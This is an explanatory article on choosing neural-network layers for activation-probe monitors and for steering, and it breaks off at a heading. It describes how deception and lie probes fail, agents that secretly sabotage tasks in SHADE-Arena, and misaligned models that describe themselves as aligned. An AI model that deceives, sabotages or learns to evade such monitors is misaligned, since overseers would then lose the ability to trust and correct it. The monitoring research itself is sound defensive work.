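# Choosing layers in neural networks for monitoring and for changing model behaviour

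## What a layer is, and how signals are read and changed there

A large language model is a neural network that passes text through a stack of processing blocks called layers. The smallest models have about a dozen layers, and GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96. Software running alongside the model can record or change the numbers that each layer produces. Developers record them to monitor the model, for example to flag a request for help with a cyberattack before the model has answered it. They change them to alter the model's behaviour, for example to make it refuse fewer harmless requests. Both uses require choosing one or more layers, which is called layer selection, and a choice that works well for one model or behaviour can work badly for another.

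### The residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. Each layer then computes an update to that vector in two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms each token's vector on its own. The layer adds its update to what was there before:

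h_l = h_(l-1) + block_l(h_(l-1))

Here h_l is the token's vector after layer l, and block_l is the update, which also depends on the vectors of earlier tokens through attention. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by an output matrix to get a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The tokens with the highest scores are the most likely to come next.

The running vector is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. The stream does no processing itself. Layers communicate through it, and whatever one layer writes stays there unless another layer removes it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components remove information by reading part of the stream and writing back its negative.

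This additive structure lets developers read or write at any depth. The vector has the same number of dimensions after layer 5 as after layer 50, so the same code works at both. A vector that a developer adds at layer 20 has the same form as an ordinary layer's update, and every later layer receives it as part of its input. But a monitor at layer 20 cannot detect something the model computes at layer 30, and a change at layer 20 does not affect the first nineteen layers' work on that token.

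Although vectors at different layers have the same length, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the way a model represents features drifts with depth. Decoders they trained on one layer lost little accuracy on neighbouring layers and generally more on distant ones. A classifier or vector built at one layer should therefore be used only at that layer unless it has been tested at others.

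Models differ in depth, so researchers often compare their layers by relative depth, which is a layer's number divided by the total number of layers. Layer 16 of 32 and layer 24 of 48 both have a relative depth of 0.5. Some papers number layers from zero and others from one, and a few count the token vector before the first layer as a layer, so a reader who copies a layer number from a paper can easily be off by one.

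### One direction for reading and for writing

An activation is the vector that the network computes for one token at one layer. A linear probe is a small classifier that turns an activation h into a single number:

score = w·h + b

The vector w holds one weight for each entry of h, and w·h is the sum of the products of matching entries. The constant b places the decision threshold at zero. Researchers usually fit w and b to labelled examples. The simplest way to obtain w is to take a difference of means, which requires no fitting. Researchers collect contrastive pairs, which are matched examples that differ in whether the behaviour is present, and subtract the average activation without the behaviour from the average activation with it.

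As a toy example, suppose each activation has only two numbers. Two prompts that a model refuses give the activations (3, 2) and (5, 2), and two similar prompts that it answers give (1, 0) and (1, 2). The averages are (4, 2) and (1, 1), so the difference of means is (3, 1). Setting w = (3, 1) and b = −9 puts the threshold halfway between the averages. The refused prompts then score 2 and 8, and the answered prompts score −6 and −4. A new prompt with activation (2, 1) scores 6 + 1 − 9 = −2, so the probe predicts that the model will answer it.

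Steering uses the same direction to change the activation. While the model runs, the developer replaces h with h + αv, where v is the steering vector and α sets the strength. With v = (3, 1) and α = 1, the new prompt's activation moves from (2, 1) to (5, 2), where one of the refused prompts lay, and its score rises from −2 to 8. With α = 0.5, it moves to (3.5, 1.5) and scores 3. A negative α moves the activation the other way, towards answering.

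When v equals w, steering raises the probe score by α times the squared length of v, here 10α, whatever the later layers do with the change. A higher probe score after steering is therefore no evidence that the model now refuses, which has to be checked by reading what it writes.

The usual measure of a probe is the AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The four toy prompts form four pairs, each with one refused and one answered prompt, and the probe ranks every pair correctly, for an AUROC of 1. Suppose we add a refused prompt that was not used to build the probe, with activation (1, 1) and score −5. It ranks above one answered prompt and below the other, so five of the six pairs are now in the right order and the AUROC falls to 0.83. The constant b does not affect the AUROC. A probe with an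 excellent AUROC can still raise far too many alarms if its threshold is set too low.

### The logit lens

A probe needs labelled examples of the property it looks for. The logit lens needs none, because it borrows the model's own output step. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020. It takes the activation at an intermediate layer, applies the model's final rescaling step, and multiplies by the output matrix:

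LogitLens(h_l) = Norm(h_l) W_U

The result shows which next token the model would favour if the remaining layers added nothing. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, these intermediate predictions get closer to the final one fairly steadily with depth.

The lens is less dependable in other models. Belrose and colleagues found that in two of them, BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top prediction in more than half of the layers was often just the input token. Their tuned lens corrects for this by fitting a small adjustment at each layer so that the decoded prediction matches the model's final output as closely as possible. On one passage given to GPT-Neo 2.7B, the plain lens produced nothing interpretable before layer 21, while the tuned lens did. So if a model appears not to have formed a prediction by some layer, the cause may be a poor lens. Both lenses also show only what an activation implies about the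 next token, and much of what a monitor looks for may not appear as a next-token prediction.

### What different depths do

If layers only add to a shared stream, removing one should leave the contributions of the rest largely in place. Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* by deleting single layers and swapping neighbouring ones, without retraining. The models kept 72–95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next token. Swapping did less harm than deletion. Either change did little harm in the middle layers but ruined every model's predictions when it involved the first layer.

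From this pattern, and from further measurements on 16 models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, Lad and colleagues proposed four stages of inference.

| Stage | What the layers do | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization (first layers) | Join word pieces and nearby tokens into words and names | Attention falls mostly on the last few tokens |
| Feature engineering (early to middle) | Build up features of meaning in context | Probes for word sense, such as a river "bank" against a robbed "bank", are most accurate near the middle |
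| Prediction ensembling (from about halfway) | Turn those features into candidate next tokens | Neurons that promote particular tokens appear, and are densest at a relative depth of about 0.85 |
| Residual sharpening (last layers) | Remove unlikely candidates | Neurons that suppress particular tokens outnumber those that promote them |

They proposed this as a hypothesis and cautioned that the boundaries between stages are approximate, that one layer can take part in several stages, and that individual tokens may follow their own paths. Later work has supported the general sequence of stages but made the boundaries harder to draw.

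Detokenization now has the most direct support. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, took words that a model normally reads as one token, such as "table", and artificially split them into two. They then used activation patching, copying activations from runs in which the model had reassembled a word into runs in which it had failed. In Llama 2 7B, copying the attention output of the second layer alone closed 53% of the gap between failure and success. A single direction in the early layers also predicted whether reassembly would succeed, with an AUROC of 0.94 for isolated words and 0.97 in natural text. The same two-step mechanism appeared in twelve models from eight families. It took one to five layers in models with rotary position encoding, now the common way of representing word order, and five to ten in models with an older scheme. It occupied the first 6% to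 30% of the layers across the twelve models, so the depth at which detokenization ends depends on the model's design.

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) used the tuned lens to trace predictions through the network. At the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, more than 75% of the top candidates were among the ten most common tokens, compared with about a third of the final predictions, and later layers overturned almost 80% of those early candidates. On multiple-choice questions, the valid options became the top candidates within the first half of the network, and the model chose among them later. They checked this by patching activations from a sentiment task into a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with one of the letters A to D after a patch in the early layers, but it answered "positive" or "negative" after a patch beyond a certain depth. That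 depth was about where the tuned lens had shown the model starting to choose among the options, which is good evidence that in this case the reading tracked something the model used.

There are more accounts of the middle layers, and they differ more. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) divides the network into mixing, compressing and refining stages, with borders where a few extremely large activations appear and later vanish. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) also has three stages, but defines them by function: encoding the input as concepts, reasoning, and putting the answer into words. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) associates the outer layers with preserving and routing the input and the middle layers with transforming it. In *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside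 computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026), a simplified theoretical model develops a similar structure during training, with the most abstract information in the middle and the second half refining the prediction. These schemes share a general movement from surface form to abstraction and back to words, but differ on how many stages there are and what marks the end of one.

Other measurements suggest that much of the middle of a network has few distinct internal boundaries. In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) measured how far each layer turns the activation vector. In Pythia 410M, the first and last layers turned it by nearly a right angle, while the layers between made small, similar turns for 99.6% of tokens. The other 0.4% were mostly the first tokens of documents. In deeper models of the same family, each middle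 layer changed the vector less, so the extra layers may refine an estimate by averaging rather than add new kinds of processing. Similarly, in *Leveraging the true depth of LLMs* (2025), running blocks between layers 4 and 29 of a 32-layer model in parallel cut its effective depth to 19 but raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by only 2.9.

The apparent role of a layer also depends on what one measures. In experiments that removed layers across several tasks, *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) found that shallow layers mattered most for retrieval and for the probability assigned to text, while reasoning and generation needed the middle and deep layers. Even within one prompt, predictions for different tokens seem to settle at different depths. In *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers*, Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa (2026)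 switched off attention updates from a chosen layer onwards and checked at what depth this stopped affecting the predictions. They conclude that stages are best understood as "coarse-grained emergent descriptors" of a less orderly process. Their evidence is thin, with detailed results for two prompts on one small model, but it fits the caveats that Lad and colleagues had already given.

Some evidence does point to sharp borders between stages. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026) skipped and repeated every contiguous block of layers in Qwen3-8B, a 36-layer model. They found a sharp border at layer 6, and accuracy collapsed whenever the skipped or repeated block straddled it. Skipping layers past a second border at layer 25 did little harm. Repeating layers 18 to 22 slightly improved accuracy. However, the study tested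 only one model on part of one benchmark. Its results are also compatible with evidence of more gradual transitions, since a border may be abrupt in one model's average behaviour while individual tokens cross it at different depths and other models have it elsewhere. The contrast between the outermost and middle layers is well supported, but the finer stages are better treated as summaries, useful for deciding where to look first but too imprecise to identify a specific layer. According to *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026), the stages are distributed differently in networks for tabular data.

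### Two questions about any layer

To find out which layers contain a piece of information, researchers run a layer sweep, which repeats the same measurement at every layer. In this case, they train a probe at each layer and compare the probes' AUROCs. The layer whose activations a monitor uses is the reading layer, which papers also call the detection layer or the probe-best layer.

To test whether altering the information at a layer changes the output, researchers steer or patch at each layer in turn and measure what the model then writes. The layer where they apply the change is called the intervention layer or, in some papers, the steering layer or the steer-best layer.

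A good answer to the first question does not settle the second. Belrose and colleagues warn that a probe can rely on features that do not contribute to the model's performance. In experiments by Lad and colleagues, word sense was easiest to read at depths where the logit lens did not yet show a confident next-token prediction.

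## Choosing the layers a monitor reads

A monitor needs a layer where the property it detects is easy to read, and the usual way to find one is a layer sweep. The sweep takes little compute, but it is harder to find test data on which a good score means that the monitor will work in use.

### Running the sweep

A sweep starts from labelled examples. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) built probes to flag conversations in which the model's output could have serious real-world consequences. They asked GPT-4o to invent high-stakes and low-stakes situations and then write user messages for each in varied tones, lengths and languages. They dropped any message that GPT-4o rated near the middle of the scale or labelled with low confidence. They tested the probes on six outside datasets, including medical notes and mental-health conversations.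 A probe that had only learned GPT-4o's writing style would do badly on these datasets.

Lies are harder to label, because a sentence is a lie only if the model believes otherwise. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained mainly on statements that contradict something earlier in the same transcript. These labels hold for any model that can follow the conversation, so they could use one dataset of 163,016 transcripts for nine models. A developer has to make new labels for each model if the labels depend on what that model knows or does.

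Next, the developer chooses which tokens the probe reads. A probe gives one score per token, and a long prompt has hundreds of thousands of tokens, so the monitor needs a rule for combining the scores. McKenzie and colleagues compared six rules. Reading only the last token consistently performed badly. A plain average over all tokens and two weighted averages performed best. One of the weighted averages, the attention probe, learns which tokens to weight more heavily.

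The rule for combining token scores can matter a lot. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind trained many probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, all reading the same layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. A linear probe that averaged over tokens missed 14% of attacks in short prompts and 99% in very long ones. A more flexible probe, which averaged within ten-token windows and took the highest window average, missed 9% in short prompts and 3% in very long ones. Averaging over a very long prompt fails because the harmless tokens far outnumber those in the attack. If an attack of 100 tokens scores +5 per token and sits among 899,900 harmless tokens that score −1 each, the average is −0.999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. A better layer would hardly help, so it makes sense to choose the rule before comparing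 layers and use the same one at every layer.

The developer then runs the examples through the model once, records the activations at each candidate layer, and trains a separate probe for each layer, because the representation changes with depth. A first sweep can skip layers. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) tested 16 of the 80 layers in Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, taking every fourth layer from 20 to 76 and then the last.

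Comparing layers requires two kinds of test data: held-out examples from the training source, to check that the probe has learned anything, and out-of-distribution data, to check that it has learned the right thing. Scores can be much lower on the out-of-distribution data. When Al Zami and colleagues trained probes at layer 40 on one dataset at a time, the probes averaged an AUROC of 0.983 on new examples from their own dataset and 0.732 on the other five. In 6 of the 30 combinations of training and test set, the probe did worse than guessing.

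The choice of layer can determine whether a probe works on such data. In one of their test sets, the model lies by denying that it knows the answer to a hazardous question, although it has shown elsewhere that it does. A probe trained on unrelated honest and deceptive statements had an AUROC of 0.109 on this set at layer 20 and 0.936 at layer 40. The layer-20 score is far below the 0.5 expected from guessing because the activations separated these lies from honest answers in the opposite direction to the lies in the training data. Reversing the sign of the probe's output would give 0.891, but nobody would know to do this without labelled examples of this kind of lie.

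### Comparing layers at the right false-alarm rate

A probe with a high AUROC can still be a poor monitor. Al Zami and colleagues tested a layer-40 probe with an AUROC of 0.936, setting its threshold so that it flagged 1% of answers to ordinary instructions. At that threshold it caught none of the 139 lies. The AUROC was high because the probe ranked the lies well against honest answers to the same kind of hazardous question, but every lie scored below the top 1% of ordinary answers. Layer 40 would have looked like an excellent choice if the sweep had not included ordinary answers.

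The comparison should therefore use each probe's recall, the share of true cases it catches, at the false-alarm rate the deployment allows. That rate depends on what happens after an alarm. The best probe of McKenzie and colleagues had an average AUROC above 0.91 on the outside datasets but caught only 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false-alarm rate, while the best language model they tried as a monitor caught 55%. Suppose a service handles a million requests a day, of which 1,000 are high-stakes. The probe would catch 430 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms. That many would be intolerable if each alarm blocked a user, but may be acceptable if each only sends the request to a slower, more accurate classifier.

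Anthropic uses a probe in this second way. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which a linear probe scores every conversation and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. The whole system refuses 0.05% of requests. The best layer may depend on the false-alarm rate, so a developer choosing a layer for that first stage should compare layers at a rate of around 5%, while a developer whose probe refuses requests on its own should compare them at 0.1% or lower.

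Kramár and colleagues instead combined all errors into one weighted number. They gave false alarms on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions 2. They chose each probe's threshold by minimising this number on validation data, and drew the final test data from different sources so that the threshold would not fit the test data too closely. Explicit weights are useful because a reader who disagrees with them can recompute the number with different ones.

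Setting a threshold for a low false-alarm rate requires many harmless examples. At a 1% rate, the threshold depends on only two examples out of 200, so a different sample could change it substantially, whereas a set of 10,000 would base it on a hundred. Harmless traffic is usually plentiful, so adding more is easy. True cases are scarcer. With 100 of them, a recall of 43% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, which is larger than the difference in recall between many neighbouring layers.

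### What a high score at the first layers means

It is worth including the token vectors from before the first layer in the sweep, even though no one would deploy a monitor there. At that point attention has not yet brought in any context. In most current models a token's vector depends only on which token it is, so a linear probe that averages over n tokens computes

score = (1/n) Σ w·e(x_t) + b

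where e(x_t) is the fixed vector for token x_t. Each word adds the same amount wherever it appears and whatever surrounds it. Such a probe can only weigh up vocabulary. If it scores 0.93 and the best middle layer scores 0.95, word choice alone nearly solves the test. The middle-layer probe may still have learned something deeper, but this test set cannot show it. The next few layers are only slightly more informative, since much of their work consists of joining word pieces into words.

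Artificial data often contains word-level shortcuts. The first messages that McKenzie and colleagues generated with GPT-4o relied too heavily on particular words to convey how much was at stake. They changed how they generated the data, then trained a classifier on word counts alone and removed the examples it could classify from words such as "minor" or "trivial". Their finished probe, which read layer 31, still flagged a message about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit, and stopped flagging it when they deleted the word "emergency". A probe on a middle layer has access to contextual information, but it will still rely on individual words if they predicted the labels in training.

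A stricter test keeps the wording the same across lies and honest answers. The wording differs in the knowledge-denial set of Al Zami and colleagues, because 125 of the 139 lies are statements that the model does not know something, while most of the honest answers are not. A rule that only checks whether the reply denies knowledge, without using activations, scores 0.916. At layer 40, the top few per cent of 1,000 random directions scored 0.926 or more, so the trained probe's 0.936 is weaker evidence that it detects lying.

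The researchers then kept only replies that said exactly "I do not know the answer", of which 78 were lies and 112 were honest. Their probes averaged over the tokens of the reply, so before the first layer the lies and the honest replies would have identical averages and the AUROC would be 0.5. Any separation at a later layer must come from information that attention has carried over from the rest of the conversation. The trained probe scored 0.779 at layer 40, and the upper limit for random directions was 0.733. Some signal about lying may remain, but much less than the original figure suggested. The lies and the honest replies also answer different questions, so the probe may be picking up the topic.

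A label that is easy to read from a model's activations can mislead. One example comes from research on emergent misalignment, the tendency of a model trained on narrow harmful data, such as insecure code, to behave badly on unrelated topics. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, produced six such models from the 64-layer Qwen 2.5 32B and trained probes at every eighth layer. Probes that predicted whether the model would describe itself as misaligned had an AUROC above 0.9 from layer 8 onwards, with almost no variation between layers. The AUROCs of probes that predicted whether a response was harmful ranged from 0.75 to 0.95 and peaked around layers 32 to 48.

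The early-layer result for self-assessment probably arises because Weckauff and colleagues averaged activations over the model's own answer, which in a self-assessment is often a label or number that directly states the assessment. They also collected 500 responses in each question format, so nearly identical answers could appear in both the training and test sets. Judging whether advice is harmful requires more context, which fits a peak in the middle of the network.

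Self-assessment would be a poor signal for monitoring harmful behaviour, even though probes for it scored best and worked at almost any depth. Three of the six models consistently identified themselves as the aligned AI system while giving harmful answers at high rates. The directions for self-assessment and harmful behaviour were almost at right angles in every model, and neither probe reliably predicted the other's label.

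### Why the best layer looks too good

Suppose a developer tests probes at 32 layers, each with a true AUROC of 0.90, and measures each AUROC with a standard error of 0.02, which is about what 130 positive and 130 negative test examples give. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the highest of the 32 scores will on average be 2.07 standard errors, or 0.041, above the true value. The developer will then report a peak of about 0.94 even though all the layers are equally good. This selection error grows slowly with the number of layers.

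| Layers compared | Expected excess of the best, in standard errors | Excess in AUROC at a standard error of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.27 | 0.025 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.035 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 0.041 |
| 80 | 2.43 | 0.049 |

Real layers are not independent. Neighbouring layers share most of the residual stream, and every probe in the sweep faces the same test examples. An ambiguous example that fools the probe at layer 20 will probably fool the one at layer 21 too. A simple model of this splits the error at layer l into a part common to all layers and a part of its own:

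error_l = σ(√ρ · z + √(1−ρ) · e_l)

Here σ is the standard error, ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two layers, and z and the e_l are independent standard normal variables. The common part z shifts every layer's score equally, so it does not affect which layer scores highest. The expected excess therefore depends only on the individual parts e_l, and is multiplied by √(1−ρ). For 32 layers it falls from 0.041 to 0.029 at a correlation of 0.5, and to 0.013 at 0.9. In practice the errors of neighbouring layers are more strongly correlated than those of distant ones, so a sweep of 32 layers behaves like a comparison of fewer independent layers. The common part still affects the score itself. If the test set happens to be easy, every layer looks better than it is, and correlation between layers does not reduce that error.

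Kramár and colleagues measured a similar effect when choosing among random starting points for training instead of among layers. They trained each probe design 100 times and kept the version with the lowest error on validation data. Compared with the median version, this reduced the error on separate test data by an average of 0.008 and a median of 0.003. For one design, the selected version did slightly worse on the test data than the median version. For another, the median version had a test error of 0.038 and the selected version 0.035, while the lowest test error among the 100 versions was 0.018. Selecting on the test data would therefore have produced a reported error about half that of the version selected on validation data. Changing the probe design made much more difference, with a median error of 0.025 for the best design and 0.064 for the averaging linear probe.

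Researchers can avoid this by using one set of examples to train the probes, another to choose the layer and a third to report the score. If they look at other layers afterwards, it helps to say so. Al Zami and colleagues chose layer 40 as their main layer in advance and noted that they chose layers 36 and 44 after seeing the data.

Selection error is also the reason to choose from a plateau of good layers instead of taking the highest-scoring layer. To find the plateau, the developer draws a new test set at random from the old one, with repeats allowed, and rescores every layer on it. After a thousand draws, the developer keeps each layer whose difference from the best could plausibly be zero. Using the same draw for every layer cancels the error they share, so the comparison is more precise than one using separate error bars. Al Zami and colleagues compared their detectors this way, and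 the method works equally well for layers.

Suppose that probes on layers 14 to 22 of a 32-layer model perform indistinguishably, and that layer 22 has the highest measured score. Layer 18 is the safer choice because it will still be inside this plateau if the plateau moves by a few layers on new data, or if someone misreads the layer numbering by one. An earlier layer such as 15 makes sense when the monitor needs its result quickly. In some models, probe quality changes little beyond about three-eighths of the depth, and then almost any layer past that point will do. If the layers on the plateau perform differently on out-of-distribution data, the monitor should read the one that performs best on that data.

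### Where published monitors read

The best-known deception probe for Llama-3.3-70B reads layer 22 of 80 (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025, *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*). Other researchers have built monitors for the same model that read layers at quite different depths.

| Source | Model | What the probe detects | Layer | How the researchers chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
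| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B | Deception | 22 of 80 | Best layer in a sweep |
| McKenzie and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B | High-stakes requests | 31 of 80 | Cross-validation with an early probe design |
| Al Zami and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B | Lies | 40 of 80 | Middle layer, fixed in advance as in earlier work |
| Kramár and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Requests for cyberattacks | Halfway | No reason stated |

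These choices are compatible because the targets and training data differ, but they show that a layer number copied from a paper about the same model is a weak guide. The reversed ranking of knowledge denials at layer 20 is especially relevant to deception probes, because Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used layer 22, only two layers away, and both probes learned from statements that a model made under honest and deceptive instructions. Layer 22 can work for the deception they tested and still fail on another kind of lie.

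McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 by cross-validation, in which they repeatedly held out part of the training data and scored the probe on it. They did this with an early probe design and later switched to the attention probe, which combines tokens differently, so a different layer could be best for the final design. Their results on outside data nevertheless show that layer 31 was good enough for the probe to compete with medium-sized language models used as monitors.

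The evidence for the Gemini layer is weaker. Kramár and colleagues compare probe designs, starting points and thresholds extensively, but they report no comparison of layers to support reading halfway through the model, so we don't know how much better another layer would have been. There is a reasonable case for the middle as a default. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained deception probes on Llama and Qwen models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and found that accuracy was near chance in the early layers, peaked in the middle and declined slightly later. Fixing the layer in advance also avoids selection error. The Gemini probes do work. The best design had a lower weighted test error than Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used as a monitor, and the work has informed probes that Google now runs in production.

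A default layer is a good starting point for a sweep, but relying on it alone can make a working method look useless. Al Zami and colleagues also tested a direction computed as the difference of means between the model playing deceptive and honest characters. It worked well at the middle layer in Llama, but in Qwen2.5-72B it stayed near chance until a relative depth of 0.71 and then reached 0.852, about as good as a probe trained on labelled lies. They chose this depth after seeing the results, so the 0.852 is probably somewhat too high, but selection error alone is far too small to explain the gap. A developer who tested only the middle of that model would have abandoned a usable method.

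### Reading several layers at once

A monitor can avoid choosing a single layer by reading several. The simplest method joins their activations into one long vector and trains a linear probe on it. For L layers the score is

score = w_1·h_1 + w_2·h_2 + … + w_L·h_L + b

A linear probe that reads several layers sums one linear score per layer, with all the weights trained together. Joint training lets it use combinations of signals that no single layer offers. If a middle layer mixes signs of harmful intent with signs of alarming vocabulary, the probe can subtract a vocabulary score computed from an early layer. It can also add up weak evidence from different layers.

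Cunningham and colleagues trained such a probe on all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4. It scores a conversation while the model is still writing. They smoothed the scores over 16 tokens in training so that a single odd token would not trigger an alarm, and set the threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They tested the probe on about 7,000 recorded attempts to obtain information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, made by people whose attempts were not in the training data. About 1.4% of these attempts succeeded against the all-layer probe, and every version with fewer layers did worse. The all-layer probe outperformed a small separate language model trained for the task and almost matched a larger one based on Claude Haiku 4.5.

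This is the best evidence that reading more layers helps, but it has limits. The test used recorded attacks, so no attacker could adapt to each version. The all-layer probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, so a threshold that refuses 0.1% of general conversations may refuse a much larger share of a chemist's. Attackers found only one serious vulnerability in the complete production system, in about 198,000 attempts over 1,736 hours. However, that system averages the probe's score with a separate classifier's, so the result does not show how much the additional layers contributed.

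The extra computation is negligible. A linear probe needs one multiplication and one addition for each number it reads, or 2Ld operations per token for L layers of width d. For a model with 46 layers and a width of 4,096, this is

2 × 46 × 4,096 = 376,832

operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion, some 21,000 times as many. Reading one layer instead of 46 would reduce the probe's cost to 8,192 operations, but the saving is too small to notice next to the cost of running the model.

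Storage is a bigger concern during development. At two bytes per number, the 46 layers produce about 377 kilobytes for every token, compared with 8 kilobytes for one layer. A conversation of 20,000 tokens takes 7.5 gigabytes instead of 164 megabytes. The two companies therefore give opposite advice. Kramár and colleagues, who read a single layer, recommend saving activations to disk so that researchers can try new probe designs quickly. Cunningham and colleagues recommend recomputing activations during training, because they found that moving saved ones took far longer than computing them again. A team without the hardware to run the full model repeatedly will find a single-layer probe much easier to improve.

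Overfitting depends on the amount of training data. In the example above, the all-layer probe has 188,416 weights and the single-layer probe has 4,096. A linear probe with more weights than training examples can almost always separate the examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. Kramár and colleagues list 3,175 training examples, fewer than the weights of even the single-layer probe. With that little data, a perfect training score would not show that either probe works on new examples, and the all-layer probe, with 46 times as many weights, could overfit more easily. Penalising large weights and using a varied dataset both reduce overfitting. Anthropic could generate large amounts of training data, and used only about a quarter of it because adding more did not improve the probe. The same design may not work as well for a developer with a few thousand examples.

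A compromise is to read a few layers spread through the network. Hollinsworth and colleagues used six relative depths for every model: 0.3, 0.42, 0.55, 0.67, 0.8 and 0.9. In an 80-layer model these would be layers 24, 34, 44, 54, 64 and 72. These fixed depths avoid a sweep for each model and leave out the earliest layers, where word-level shortcuts are easiest to learn.

They compared two ways of combining the six layers. The first method trains a separate probe on each layer and averages the results, leaving out any layer whose training loss stayed above 0.6. Constant guessing gives a loss of about 0.69 on balanced data, so this rule removes only layers whose probes learned almost nothing, and all six layers passed in the final probes. Averaging also cancels some of the noise in the individual layers, and it creates no selection error because it doesn't involve choosing a single best layer.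 The second method uses one larger probe that reads all six layers together. One version, the axial probe, is a small transformer that passes information between tokens and between layers.

The main test was whether the probes could detect sabotage by AI agents. In SHADE-Arena, an agent works on an ordinary task while secretly pursuing another that the user did not request. After each step, Hollinsworth and colleagues added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores after the answers "Yes" and "No". At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best probe for each of the three largest models caught more sabotage steps than a strong language model that read the agent's actions. The researchers set the thresholds for this false-alarm rate on the test data, so recall in a new deployment could be lower. The monitored model also has to do some extra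 computation to process the added question, which isn't needed when a probe only reads activations the model has already produced.

For most of the large models, averaging worked nearly as well as reading the layers together, with AUROCs within 0.05 of each other. The exception was Kimi K3, where the jointly trained probes scored 0.98, an average of linear probes scored 0.89, and an average of small neural networks scored 0.94. Combining layers can't be credited with the whole difference, because the joint probes also read every token of the last two turns, while the averaged probes read only one token. The joint probes also had far more weights than the averaged linear probes, though fewer than the averaged neural networks. The main comparison has no single-layer probe, so it does not measure how much reading six layers gained over reading one well-chosen layer.

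These results favour starting a new monitor with one layer from the plateau and adding others only if it misses too many attacks at the required false-alarm rate. Three to six spread-out layers are a sensible next step, since they capture much of the variation across depth and need far less storage than all the layers. Reading every layer is easiest to justify when training data are plentiful and even a small reduction in missed attacks is valuable.

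Timing can also limit the choice. A probe at layer 31 of 80 can score a token after the model has done less than 40% of its work on that token, while a probe that includes the last layer can't produce a score until the model has run every layer. For a monitor that blocks harmful requests, this delay hardly matters, because the model processes the whole prompt before it writes the first word of an answer. But if the alarm must trigger a change to the activations during the same pass, the monitor can read only layers before the one being changed.

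## Finding the intervention layer by testing every layer

A good probe score at a layer does not show that changing that layer will alter behaviour, so a developer needs a separate sweep to find the intervention layer. In an intervention sweep, the developer computes a steering vector at every layer, adds it at several strengths, and measures the change in behaviour and the damage to other abilities. The developer then confirms the chosen layer and strength on examples not used in the sweep. A probe sweep can read all the layers from a single run, but an intervention sweep needs a separate run for every combination of layer and strength. Most of the design work therefore goes into testing fewer combinations.

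### What to measure

The cheapest test uses questions with two possible answers, only one of which shows the behaviour. The model assigns each answer a logit, and the difference between the two logits equals the gap between the answers' log-probabilities. Steerability is the slope s of this gap against the steering strength α:

gap(α) ≈ gap(0) + s·α

Suppose the gap is −1.0 at α = −1, −0.2 without steering and 0.6 at α = 1, so the slope is 0.8. The probability of the behaviour, counting only the two answers, is 1/(1 + e^(−gap)), which rises from 0.27 at α = −1 to 0.65 at α = 1. If the gap without steering is 4, the same slope raises the probability only from 0.96 to 0.99. The slope is better for comparing layers across questions with different starting points, but the probability shows how much the answers would change. The gap changes linearly with α only at moderate strengths, and strong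 enough steering can reverse the trend.

Two-choice questions do not measure what the model writes when it answers freely. To measure that, a person or another language model has to rate complete answers for the behaviour. The answers also need a separate rating for coherence, which covers whether the text is fluent, stays on topic and comes to an end. Otherwise, a vector that turns every answer into gibberish could be mistaken for one that removes refusals.

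Side effects show up as lost accuracy on standard benchmarks. A more sensitive measure compares the model's next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts before steering (p_0) and after it (p_α), using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ p_0(x) · log(p_0(x) / p_α(x))

The sum runs over all possible next tokens x. If steering moves the probabilities of two candidates from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is 0.037. If the probabilities don't change, it is zero. Computing the divergence requires no labels, but it counts harmless changes in wording as well as harmful ones.

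### Matching the strength at each layer

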